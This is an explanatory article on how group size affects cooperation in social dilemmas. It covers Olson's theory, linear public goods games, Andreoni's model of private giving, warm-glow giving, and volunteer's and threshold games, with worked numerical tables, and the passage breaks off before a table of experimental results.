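# Group size and cooperation: why the share of cooperators can vanish in large groups, and what enforcement can do about it

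## What is a large-group social dilemma, and what exactly is said to vanish?

A public good is something that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they contributed to it, such as clean air, a flood wall, or a tax break that an industry's lobbyists have won. Each person may therefore gain by leaving others to contribute, even though all would be better off if everyone contributed. Economists call this a social dilemma. A person who contributes is a cooperator, and one who benefits without contributing is a free rider.

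Many writers have held that the dilemma gets worse in larger groups. Many mathematical models support a strong form of this claim, in which the share of people who cooperate falls towards zero as the number who share the good (n) rises without limit. Akira Okada showed in *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements* (1993) that this can happen even when people are free to create an agency that enforces cooperation. Other models and a fair amount of evidence suggest the opposite. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it arises because people enlarge the group in different ways or measure different things when they say that cooperation vanishes.

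### Hume's meadow and Olson's theory

David Hume gave the classic early example in a passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reprints. Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners cannot, because they would struggle to draw up so complicated a plan, and struggle more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". When there are two owners, each is pivotal, meaning that his choice decides whether the meadow is drained, but probably nobody is pivotal among a thousand.

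The economist Mancur Olson turned this kind of observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people in a large group will not act together to further a shared interest, even if they are rational and agree completely about the goal. Social scientists at the time commonly assumed that they would.

The argument rests on comparing one person's gain from a good with the cost of providing it. Let V be the good's value to the whole group, F the fraction of V that one member receives, and C the cost of providing the good. A member will pay for the good alone if F × V is greater than C. Suppose a flood wall costs 50,000 and is worth 1,000,000 to the landowners behind it. If ten landowners share that value equally, each gains 100,000, so any of them would come out ahead by building the wall alone. If a thousand share it equally, each gains only 1,000,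 so anyone who built it alone would lose money.

Even a member who buys some of the good buys too little. She stops when her fraction of the gain from one more unit equals its cost, but it would be best for the group if she continued until the full gain equaled the cost. She stops earlier when her fraction is smaller.

Olson also counted the costs of organising. When no single member will pay for the good, people have to find one another, bargain over who pays what, and perhaps hire staff. These costs rise with n, and the group must cover a minimum amount of them before it gets any of the good.

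Free riding also becomes safer as groups grow. When one member of a small association stops paying, the others notice their own costs rise and may stop too, so each member has a reason to keep paying. In a large association, nobody notices or reacts. Olson called such a group "latent" because it has the capacity to act, but its members have no individual reason to use it.

On this account, a selective incentive can mobilise a latent group by rewarding or punishing individuals according to whether they have contributed. For example, early trade unions offered their members cheap group insurance. Coercion is a negative selective incentive, and Olson thought that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. In a footnote, he also considered and rejected a poll in which members pledge to pay provided that nearly everyone else does. If the scheme can go ahead without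 a few people, each member will hope to be one of them, and if it needs every pledge, each can hold out for a bribe. The same difficulty arises in later models of voluntary agreements.

### The dilemma in numbers

Most modern work uses a simpler set-up than Olson's, the linear public goods game. Each of n people receives the same sum of money and decides how much of it to put into a common account. Every unit in the account yields r units in total (the total return), which the group divides equally, so each member receives m = r/n from it (the private return). The literature calls m the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. One person's payoff is then:

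payoff = what one keeps + m × total contributions

A dilemma exists when m is below 1 but r = n × m is above 1. Each unit given then returns less than one unit to the contributor but more than one unit to the group as a whole.

A close relative is the n-person prisoner's dilemma, a many-player version of the two-player game. In the version used in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014), each person either does nothing or pays a cost c to create a larger benefit b, which the other n − 1 people share equally. A cooperator gets none of the benefit she creates, so cooperating costs her c at any group size. Other authors use the name for any game in which each person prefers to defect, each prefers the others to cooperate, and all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. By that broader definition, the linear public goods game is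 also an n-person prisoner's dilemma.

If everyone starts with 10 units and r is 2.4, then m is 0.6 in a group of four. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 0.6 × 40 = 24 units, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. But if one person keeps her 10 units while the other three contribute everything, she ends with 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28.

If this group grows to 100 members, holding the total return at 2.4 shrinks the private return to 0.024, while holding the private return at 0.6 raises the total return to 60.

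| | n = 4 | n = 100, fixed total return | n = 100, fixed private return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return r | 2.4 | 2.4 | 60 |
| Private return m | 0.6 | 0.024 | 0.6 |
| Each person's payoff if all contribute | 24 | 24 | 600 |
| Each person's payoff if nobody contributes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff of a lone free rider | 28 | 33.76 | 604 |
| Payoff of a lone contributor | 6 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Net personal cost of contributing all 10 | 4 | 9.76 | 4 |

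With a fixed total return, the larger group faces a harsher dilemma because the gain from full cooperation is still 24, while the personal cost of cooperating has more than doubled. With a fixed private return, cooperating costs the individual no more than before, and the gain from full cooperation is 25 times as large. People would probably respond differently to these two changes.

Much of the argument over group size comes from mixing the effect of the number of people, n, with the effect of a change in each person's private return. Isaac and Walker set out to separate the two in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988). Their later paper with Williams, *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994), calls the effect of n at a constant private return a "pure numbers" effect, as distinct from crowding, where each extra person dilutes what the others receive.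 Barcelo and Capraro point out that the two standard games differ in how the benefit of full cooperation changes with n. It grows in the public goods game, where researchers usually hold the private return m constant, but not in the prisoner's dilemma with a constant benefit b and cost c. In their experiments, cooperation rose with n in the public goods game and fell in the prisoner's dilemma. Many real goods probably lie in between. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) suggests that the return typically climbs quickly with the early contributions and then levels off.

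Outside the laboratory, which of the two cases applies depends on whether the good costs more when more people use it. Oliver and Marwell (1988) illustrate this in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* with purchases for a university department. Suppose that the members must share all computer terminals and that half the members want to work at any time. Ten people then need five terminals, and a hundred need fifty. A member who buys one terminal for 500 dollars improves her own access by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. For the purchase to be worthwhile, she must value full access at more than 5,000 dollars in the small department and 50,000 in the large one. A software licence that covers the whole computer, by contrast, costs the same however many people use it, and a buyer who wants it for her own work loses nothing when others use it too.

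Oliver and Marwell think that most goods of political interest resemble the licence. Lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company or a thousand will benefit. They conclude that Olson's claim about size is "either tautological or wrong". That seems a little harsh, since Olson did state the claim as an empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want generally cost more than any one member stands to gain. But this depends on costs and private returns, and group size alone does not establish it. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues similarly read Olson as making a claim about large groups in which m is close to zero.

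Olson also conceded that if a good is cheap enough for one person to buy alone, that person will still buy it after millions of others join the group, provided they don't raise its cost. But he argued that the amount bought would be a tiny fraction of the best amount for the group, which rises with every newcomer who benefits. So the amount provided can stay constant while the shortfall grows.

### Four things that might vanish

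"Cooperation declines in large groups" can refer to at least four quantities:

- the share of cooperators, meaning the fraction of the group that contributes
- the number of cooperators
- the amount of the good that the group provides
- the probability that the group provides the good at all

As a group grows, the share of its members who cooperate can fall while the number who cooperate rises. For example, when the power fails in a neighbourhood, someone has to telephone the electricity company. Oliver and Marwell observe that a higher proportion of people may call when the outage is small, while the total number of calls is usually greater when it is large. In both cases the company almost certainly hears about the fault.

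In another of their examples, one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay a whole installation's fee for joining an international network, whatever the installation's size. The chance of having at least one such user is about 10 per cent with 10 users and about 63 per cent with 100. With 1,000 it is practically 100 per cent. The example leaves out free riding among the willing. An installation of 1,000 has about ten people who would each pay, and each has some reason to wait for another to do it.

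The number of contributors can even fall as the group grows, while the amount raised stays the same. Oliver and Marwell imagine users pooling money for a 125-dollar program. They are willing to give 5 dollars on average, some more and some less. Larger groups contain more people willing to give well above the average. If the most generous pay first, it takes 20 contributors to reach 125 dollars in a group of 100, 17 in a group of 1,000 and 16 in a group of 10,000.

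For the limit results, the most important distinction is between the share of cooperators and the probability that the good is provided. Suppose each of n people contributes with probability 3/n. As n grows, the expected share of cooperators goes to zero, but the expected number stays at three, and the chance that at least one person contributes stays at about 95 per cent or higher. If one contributor is enough, the good is nearly always provided even though the share of cooperators vanishes. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) finds a less favourable version of this pattern when the good requires several contributors. Each person's probability of contributing converges to zero, and the probability of provision also falls, but it levels off above zero if the cost of contributing is low enough.

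### Why size alone changes nothing in the simplest game

In models of this kind, the predicted behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing only her own choice. In the linear public goods game, each unit a player contributes costs her 1 and returns m to her, which is less than 1, whatever the others do. If players care only about their own money, the only equilibrium is therefore for everybody to contribute nothing. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds does not change this, because nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

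This holds for four players just as it does for a hundred. The share of cooperators in equilibrium is zero at every n, and growth has nothing left to destroy. (People in laboratories usually do contribute something, which is a separate matter.)

The telephone call is different because each neighbour's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose only two neighbours have lost power. A repair is worth 10 to each of them, and calling reduces the caller's payoff by 2. Each is better off calling if the other won't, and waiting if the other will. This gives two equilibria in which exactly one neighbour calls, but nothing in the game determines which one. In a third equilibrium, both use a mixed strategy, meaning that each chooses at random with a fixed probability. A player will randomise only if both options give her the same expected payoff. Calling yields 10 − 2 = 8, and waiting yields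 an average of 10p, where p is the probability that the other calls, so p must be 0.8. Since both neighbours use the same p, this is a symmetric mixed equilibrium. The chance that neither calls is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Most claims that the share of cooperators vanishes are claims that such a p approaches zero as n grows.

One can also read p as the fraction of callers in a large population whose members meet in random pairs, so that no individual has to choose at random. In replicator dynamics, a model of how that fraction changes, strategies that earn more than average become more common. If 90 per cent of people are callers, waiting earns 9 on average and calling earns 8, so waiting spreads. If 70 per cent are callers, waiting earns only 7, so calling spreads. The population settles at 80 per cent callers. In the linear public goods game, the same process eliminates contributors, because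 free riders earn more at every mix of strategies.

In the telephone game, unlike the linear game, one person's action can decide the outcome. Such a threshold is one of several features that let group size affect cooperation. Another is diminishing returns from the good, so that the first units are worth more to a member than they cost her, but she becomes less willing to add more as others give. A third is repeated interaction with no known last round, since people can then respond tomorrow to what others did today. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) starts from Hume's meadow and notes that large groups often cooperate nevertheless, typically where they can observe individuals accurately and punish only those who deviate. Finally, people may be able to set up an institution that binds its members to contribute, and they then face the dilemma when deciding whether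 to join.

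## Why do most people stop giving even when they want the public good?

Most real goods have diminishing returns, unlike the good in the linear game. The first thousand books improve a town library more than the tenth thousand, so someone may well pay for the early ones even if nobody else does.

The standard model of private giving to a public good comes from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each person starts with wealth w, gives g, and keeps x = w − g for private consumption. People choose their gifts at the same time, and each cares about her own gift only because it adds to the total, G, which everyone enjoys in full. Adding people to the group doesn't reduce anyone's benefit from G, so this is a case of fixed private return, which seemed more favorable to cooperation in large groups.

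### Who gives

Suppose a person's utility is x^α G^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the weight she puts on private consumption. She can treat what others give as an addition to her own wealth, except that she cannot take any of it out of the pot. With this utility she wants to spend a fraction α of the combined sum on herself and have the rest in G. If she gives anything, she therefore ends with

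x = αG/(1 − α)

G is the same for everyone, so all givers with the same α end up with the same private consumption, however rich they were at the start. This amount is also the cutoff for giving. Anyone with more wealth than that gives away the excess, and everyone else gives nothing.

In a group of ten people with wealth of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and with α = 0.7, only the richest three give in equilibrium. Their gifts are about 4.13, 2.13 and 0.13, which makes a total of 6.38 and a wealth cutoff of 14.88. The other seven also want the good, but the three already provide so much that none of the seven would add to it. The person with 13, for example, would give only if the others' total fell below 5.57. This threshold is her free-riding level, the amount that others must provide before she stops giving. With the utility above, it equals (1 − α)w/α for a person with wealth w. Andreoni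 and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, use these levels to sort any group into givers and free riders, even when tastes differ.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian show that small transfers among givers never change the total given, though larger ones can by changing who gives. In the model, if the person with 19 hands one unit to the person with 17, each has 18 and gives 3.13, and the total stays at 6.38. For the same reason, if the government taxes each giver by a small amount and spends the money on the good, each giver cuts her gift by exactly that amount, which economists call complete crowding out.

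### Andreoni's limit

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that the fraction of people who give falls to zero as the population grows. The argument is short when everyone has the same tastes and wealth has an upper limit.

Somebody must always give, because with this utility function the first unit of the good is worth any price. That giver's wealth exceeds the cutoff, so the cutoff is always below the highest wealth. Since the cutoff is a fixed multiple of G, G is bounded too, and the average gift must approach zero as the group grows. If the cutoff settled below the top of the wealth distribution, a fixed fraction of the population would have wealth well above it and would give away the excess, which would keep the average gift from approaching zero. The cutoff must therefore rise to the top of the distribution, and the share of people above it vanishes.

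Spreading wealth evenly between 0 and 20, with α still at 0.7, gives the following equilibria:

| n | Cutoff | Number who give | Share who give | Average gift of a giver | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.88 | 3 | 30% | 2.13 | 6.38 |
| 100 | 18.23 | 9 | 9% | 0.87 | 7.81 |
| 10,000 | 19.82 | 92 | 0.9% | 0.09 | 8.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.98 | 925 | 0.09% | 0.01 | 8.56 |

When the population grows a hundredfold, the number of givers grows only about tenfold, so their share falls to about a tenth of what it was. Total giving also rises, but it cannot exceed 8.57, the level at which someone with wealth of 20 gives nothing.

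The result holds even if wealth has no upper limit. G can then keep growing, but the cutoff rises with it, and almost everyone still falls below it. The share of givers also shrinks towards zero when people's tastes differ, at least when there are only a few types of people, the case Andreoni analysed. The total then rises towards the highest free-riding level in the population, and everyone with a lower level stops giving along the way. The last givers are rich, unusually keen on the good, or both.

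Exact equality among the richest does make a difference. If everyone has the same wealth, nobody drops out before the others, so everyone gives. Wakayama and Yamato (2019) analyze this case in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, though they mainly study the separate decision of whether to join such a scheme. When everyone has wealth of 10 and α is 0.7, their formula gives a total contribution of 3n/(1 + 0.7(n − 1)). The best total for the group is 3n, with each person giving 3.

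| n | Each person's gift | Total given | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.53 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 4.11 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.27 | 300 |
| Limit | 0 | 4.29 | no limit |

The share of cooperators is 100 per cent at every n, and yet cooperation has clearly failed.

### Larger groups can still provide more

Olson thought that larger groups would generally provide less. In 1974 John Chamberlin and Martin McGuire separately argued instead that the total amount of a pure public good can rise as the group grows, even while each person gives less. Chamberlin stressed that the effect of group size depends on whether one person's use of the good leaves less for others. The total rises in both tables above, which supports their argument.

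Andreoni and McGuire prove more generally that adding people can never reduce the total, provided that anyone who becomes richer would want more of both private consumption and the public good. Suppose the total did fall when newcomers arrived. Every original giver would still give, because the total would be even further below her free-riding level. She would also consume less privately, since she wants private consumption and the public good to rise and fall together, so she would give more than before. But if every original giver gives more, the total cannot have fallen.

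Members of a large group may be better off than members of a small one. In the equal-wealth example, utility is 5.4 for a person alone, 6.4 for each member of a pair and 7.7 for each member of a group of 100. With the best total, though, each member of the group of 100 would reach 21.6. In this model the shortfall grows with group size, as Olson claimed, but the amount provided does not shrink.

In Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning depends on its members' total effort. The prize may be partly private, so that a larger group has to split it more ways. Larger groups are still at least as likely to win if doubling one's effort at least quadruples its cost.

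When the prize is wholly private, doubling the group halves each member's stake. If the cost of effort is quadratic, each member then halves her effort, so the group's total effort stays the same. If costs rise more steeply than that, she cuts her effort by less than half, and the larger group produces more in total. The larger group also produces more with quadratic costs if any part of the prize is public. When costs rise more gently, it produces more only if a large enough share of the prize is public.

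Nobody in this model stops contributing altogether, because the first bit of effort is almost no burden. That may be true of signing a petition, but even a small gift of money leaves the giver with less to spend on other things.

### What people actually give to charity

Charity is an obvious test of Andreoni's limit, since millions of people may care about the same hungry strangers or endangered forest. The prediction fails badly there, and Andreoni himself concluded that the model has "little, if any, predictive power" for charity. In the surveys he used, over 85 per cent of American households gave something. The poorest quarter of households gave an average of 70 dollars in 1971, compared with 350 dollars for the richest quarter, whereas the model predicts that the poor give nothing.

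Later figures vary with the question, but none is near zero:

- The Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *The Giving Environment* reports that the share of American households that gave to charity fell from 66.2 per cent in 2000 to 49.6 per cent in 2018.
- In *Charity*, a working paper based on a different household survey, about 47 per cent gave at least 500 dollars in both 1991 and 2021.
- In December 2025, 76 per cent of American adults told pollsters that they had given money in the past year, according to Gallup's *Volunteerism Has Recovered From Pandemic Low*.
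- In AP-NORC's *Most adults have donated to charities this year*, a poll from the same month, only 21 per cent said that their household had given nothing.
- Worldwide, six in ten people gave money in 2025, according to *Donor Insights*, from the Charities Aid Foundation (CAF).

Some of this giving is a poor test of the theory. Only 34 per cent of people in the CAF survey gave to charities, and slightly more gave directly to someone in need. A gift to the giver's own congregation may also help pay for something that a few hundred people share. But 69 per cent of the Americans in Gallup's poll had given to non-religious organisations, so religious giving cannot explain most of the gap.

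The amounts people give are also hard to reconcile with the model. Andreoni and Payne (2013) report in *Charitable Giving* that individual Americans gave about 2 per cent of their disposable income throughout the four decades to 2010. The population grew by about half in that time, so if the total had hit a ceiling set by the richest, the percentage should have fallen by roughly a third.

The model correctly predicts that richer people are more likely to give, and Andreoni and Payne see signs that giving is becoming more concentrated among the wealthy. But the model also predicts that almost everyone else will have stopped giving.

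### Pleasure in the act of giving

The usual fix is to drop the assumption that people value their gifts only for what they add to G. Bernheim's *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) had already argued that this assumption leads to untenable conclusions. In papers from 1989 and 1990, Andreoni proposed that people also enjoy the act of giving itself, and he called this enjoyment warm glow.

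A little pleasure from one's own gift is enough to keep gifts from shrinking to zero as the group grows. In the earlier example, everyone has wealth of 10, and utility can be written in logarithms as 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln G. Adding a third term, 0.014 ln g, for the pleasure of one's own gift raises each person's gift in a group of 100 from 0.04 to 0.24. As n grows further, the gift approaches 0.20, or about 2 per cent of wealth, instead of zero, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

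The group would do best if each person gave about 3.1, so even a very large group still raises only about 6 per cent of the ideal total. Warm glow can explain why so many people give, but it doesn't imply that they give enough.

Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, worked out what happens to crowding out when such donors become very numerous. Suppose that when a charity receives one more unit from elsewhere, a single donor cuts her gift by 1 − q. With n identical donors who also respond to one another, the fraction of a government grant that they cancel out is

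A/(1 + A), where A = n(1 − q)/q

If q stays at 0.9, one donor cancels 10 per cent of the grant, ten donors cancel 53 per cent, and a thousand cancel 99 per cent, with each responding to what is left after the others' cuts. But q may rise as the charity gets richer, because an extra unit then matters less to each donor and her gift depends more on the pleasure of giving. As n grows, crowding out disappears if 1 − q shrinks faster than 1/n, becomes complete if it shrinks more slowly, and stays partial only if the two rates match exactly. In the logarithmic example, 1 − q shrinks roughly as 1/n², so donors eventually ignore the grant.

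This may explain why laboratory and field results differ. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), Andreoni put students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens, with payoffs set so that each student would contribute three tokens in equilibrium. Some groups faced a "tax" that took two tokens from everyone for the public good. If crowding out had been complete, the average contribution, including the tax, would have stayed the same. It rose by 0.57 tokens, so the students offset 71.5 per cent of the tax. That suggests some private benefit from giving, but the taxed students could not contribute less than two tokens, so the experiment may have understated crowding out.

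Ribar and Wilhelm studied 125 international relief and development organisations between 1986 and 1992 and found little crowding out. Their theory allows for this result when there are many donors.

Because voters and donors are the same people, a popular cause may attract both government grants and private gifts, which hides crowding out, the fall in giving that grants cause. *Charitable Giving*, an encyclopedia entry (Andreoni 2007), reports that Abigail Payne's estimate of crowding out rose from about zero to about 50 per cent after she corrected for this. Later work by Andreoni and Payne found that charities raise less money after receiving a grant partly because they cut back on fundraising. Crowding-out estimates are therefore weaker evidence of donors' motives than one might hope.

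Warm glow, the pleasure people get from giving, doesn't always stop the share of givers from vanishing. *Andreoni-McGuire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* (Yildirim, 2013) extends the earlier sorting method to donors who enjoy giving. If every donor has a finite free-riding level, meaning they would stop once others gave enough, crowding out is complete in a large economy. If a non-negligible fraction of people would keep giving however much others gave, crowding out is zero. The share of givers probably depends on the same distinction. Someone who enjoys giving to a needy charity but would stop if it were rich enough is still a potential free rider. The share can last only if enough people enjoy giving whether or not the charity needs their money, and their gifts are then more like private purchases than contributions to a shared project.

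### Many causes instead of one

*Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) keeps the assumption of altruism but drops the assumption of a single public good. In this model, people care about many causes, but each person has a favourite, such as animal rights or journalism, and gives only to that. An animal lover cannot rely on conservationists to fund animal rights, because conservationists give their money to forests.

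How much each person gives then depends on how many people share her favourite cause. Chung compares two ways New York might grow. If newcomers resemble the existing residents, each cause gains ever more supporters and each person's giving shrinks towards nothing, as in the older models. If they bring new causes, so that the number of supporters per cause stays bounded, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gives at least some fixed share of her budget, however large the city becomes.

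This probably explains some giving to small and local causes, but it is less convincing for large charities such as the Red Cross. When people differ in wealth, Chung's proof guarantees only that the richest supporter of each cause gives. If each cause has ten supporters, at least 10 per cent of the population gives, but if each has a million, the guaranteed share falls to one in a million. More people may give, but if all of a large charity's supporters care only about its total income, Andreoni's argument applies to them as it did to the whole economy.

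## What happens when a few contributors are enough?

In Andreoni's model, people can always add a little more of the good. Other goods need a fixed number of people and gain nothing from extra ones. For example, one call to the electricity company is enough to get the power restored, and three neighbours are enough to clear a fallen tree from the road.

### One volunteer

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the case in which one contributor is enough. Each of n people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer at a cost c. If at least one person volunteers, everyone gets a benefit b, greater than c. If nobody does, everyone gets nothing. The benefit to each person does not depend on group size, so there is no crowding.

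The two neighbours in the telephone example were playing this game, and the same reasoning gives the symmetric mixed equilibrium for any n. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. Someone who waits gets b unless all n − 1 others wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The two choices are equally good when

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

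If volunteering costs half of what the benefit is worth, the formula gives these results:

| n | Probability that each person volunteers | Expected number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.70 | 0.497 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The share of cooperators vanishes, but the expected number settles at the natural logarithm of b/c, which is about 0.69 here.

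Extra potential helpers make help less likely. At any group size, each person is indifferent between volunteering and waiting only if the chance that nobody else volunteers equals c/b. The chance that nobody at all volunteers is c/b multiplied by 1 − p, the chance that that person waits too. In a large group each person is very likely to wait, so this second factor barely reduces the risk. In the telephone game, where c/b is 0.2, the chance that nobody calls rises from 4 per cent with two neighbours to almost 20 per cent with a thousand. Oliver and Marwell's confidence that the company will hear about a large outage therefore depends on people not reasoning in this way.

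Group size doesn't change anyone's expected payoff, though. It is b − c at every n, because a volunteer gets that for certain and waiting must be equally good. A large group could do much better. If the members picked one volunteer at random, the average payoff would be b − c/n, which approaches b as n grows.

The result also depends on everyone having the same cost. If costs differ and each person knows only her own, people with low enough costs volunteer, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone whose cost is very low. Nöldeke and Peña cite a 2002 model of this kind by Johnson, in which expected payoffs rise with n but the chance of provision can rise or fall. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes identical people whose cost falls steeply as more of them volunteer. The chance of provision can then rise with n if the cost is low enough.

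### When the good needs several people

Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal introduced a more general game in 1984, in which the good needs k contributors. Suppose that k is more than one but less than n, and that contributors lose their cost if too few people come forward. A contribution then changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 people contribute. In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, the chance of being pivotal in this way must equal the cost as a fraction of the benefit:

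C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k) = c/b

Here C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from n − 1. The left side is zero when p is 0, because too few others contribute, and when p is 1, because too many do. It peaks at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1). If c/b is below the peak value, two values of p solve the equation. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since a lone contributor would achieve nothing.

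Nöldeke and Peña concentrate on the higher solution, which gives everyone the best payoff of the symmetric equilibria. Suppose that clearing the tree takes three people, is worth 10 to each neighbour, and costs each helper 2:

| n | Share who help | Expected number of helpers | Chance that the tree is cleared | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 3.80 | 91% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 36% | 3.65 | 77% | 7.0 |
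| 100 | 3.3% | 3.35 | 65% | 6.5 |
| Limit | 0 | 3.31 | 64% | 6.4 |

The last row comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when each is rare and independent and the average number is λ. In a very large group, the equation for p becomes

e^(−λ) × λ^(k−1)/(k−1)! = c/b

where λ is the expected number of helpers. With k = 3 and c/b = 0.2, the higher solution is 3.31, and a Poisson variable with that average is at least three 64 per cent of the time.

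The average payoff falls in this table, whereas it stayed constant when one volunteer was enough. Nöldeke and Peña prove that, for any k above one, both the average payoff and the chance of provision in the best symmetric equilibrium always fall as n grows. The expected number of contributors can rise or fall. When three people are enough, it eventually rises with n if the cost is below about a tenth of the benefit, so larger groups then contribute more in total but are less likely to get the good.

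If the cost is too high, provision stops once the group reaches a certain size. If helping with the tree costs 3 instead of 2, a group of eleven can still clear it about 43 per cent of the time, but in a group of twelve the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to help. At a cost of 3, helping is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly two of the other eleven turn up is at least 30 per cent, and that chance is never more than 29.9 per cent, whatever p is. For cooperation to survive at every n, the cost can be at most 27 per cent of the benefit when the good needs three people, and at most 17.5 per cent when it needs six.

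This assumes that k stays fixed as n grows. Palfrey and Rosenthal argued that if the good needs contributions from a constant fraction of the group, the mixed equilibria eventually disappear at any positive cost, because the chance that the others fall exactly one contributor short shrinks towards zero and so eventually drops below c/b.

Refunding contributors after a failure removes the risk of paying for nothing, but Nöldeke and Peña show that participation, payoffs and the chance of provision still fall as the group grows. This holds at least when the cost of contributing is low enough for cooperation to survive at every group size without refunds.

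### Tipping points

In replicator dynamics, p is the share of contributors, and people now meet in groups of n instead of pairs. When p is between the two solutions, the chance of being pivotal is greater than c/b, so contributors earn more than free riders and their share grows. Outside that range, they earn less and their share shrinks. The higher solution is therefore a stable mix, and the lower one is a tipping point below which cooperation dies out.

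In the tree example, the tipping point is 24 per cent in groups of five, 11 per cent in groups of ten and 1.1 per cent in groups of 100. The stable share also falls, from 76 to 36 to 3.3 per cent. Nöldeke and Peña proved in 2018 that both values fall as group size increases in a large class of such games. Cooperation can therefore start from a smaller share of cooperators in larger groups, but it settles at a lower level. The gap between the two values also narrows, so a smaller shock can push the population below the tipping point.

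The order in which groups change size can therefore matter. A population with 20 per cent contributors loses them all if it meets in groups of five. If it meets in groups of ten, the share of contributors rises to 36 per cent, and switching to groups of five then raises it to 76 per cent. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) finds a similar pattern in a model where volunteers share a reward. In that model, volunteering is highest when groups first grow and then shrink.

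The outcome is different if the good is provided only when the number of free riders does not exceed a fixed limit, however large the group is. For example, a hacker may attack an organisation only if more than a certain number of employees have ignored its security rules. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) analyses this case. The number of contributors needed grows with n. The share of cooperators at the stable mix also rises with n, and it approaches 100 per cent if the cost is low enough.

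Suppose that the group can tolerate one free rider and that contributing costs a tenth of the benefit. As groups grow from three members to 100, the stable share of cooperators rises from 94.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of provision from 99.2 to 99.4 per cent. But cooperation also becomes harder to establish. In groups of three, it takes hold unless more than about 95 per cent of the population start as free riders, whereas in groups of 100 it collapses if more than 3.6 per cent do. Peña and colleagues prove that the range of starting points that leads to cooperation shrinks towards zero as groups grow. They also find that the average payoff always falls with group size, and that the chance of provision falls too when the cost is relatively high. Larger groups can therefore sustain almost universal cooperation in this game, but they may never reach it without help at the start.

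In the model from *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024), contributions can reinforce one another, and increasing group size first promotes cooperation, then suppresses it, and finally promotes it again.

### Deciding who acts

The failures in the volunteer and tree games arise because people act independently and all use the same probability. If everyone knows which k people will act, each of the k knows that the group won't get the good without her, so she does her part, and nobody else has a reason to join in. This is a Nash equilibrium at every n, and the group gets the good for certain, even though the share of cooperators, k/n, still goes to zero as n grows.

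Groups struggle to settle on one of these unequal equilibria because there are so many. A group of 100 can pick three helpers in 161,700 ways, and each member prefers the ones that leave her out. The group needs some way to single one out, perhaps a rota, a conversation, or a visible difference such as who lives nearest the tree. People who deal with one another repeatedly can also take turns.

Trial and error may also determine whether a group provides the good. David Myatt and Chris Wallace modelled shortsighted players who repeat a threshold game, usually choosing the best response to what the others are doing but sometimes making mistakes. Nöldeke and Peña note that the equilibrium this process selects provides the good either always or never.

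In the simplest version of this process, where all mistakes are equally likely, the group stops helping more easily than it starts. If one of the three helpers the tree needs drops out by mistake, the other two are wasting their effort and may quit before a replacement arrives. If nobody is helping, two people must start by mistake before a third has any reason to join them. The effort and benefits of helping also affect the outcome if people make mistakes less often when they have more to lose.

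### Volunteers in experiments

The formula for the volunteer's dilemma predicts that in larger groups each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested both predictions in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, using groups of 2 to 12 people who played for money over 20 rounds. People did volunteer less often in larger groups, but those groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer.

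Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of up to about 100 people. The 648 participants, in Amsterdam and Valencia, each made a single decision. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group 10 euros, and volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share the formula predicts.

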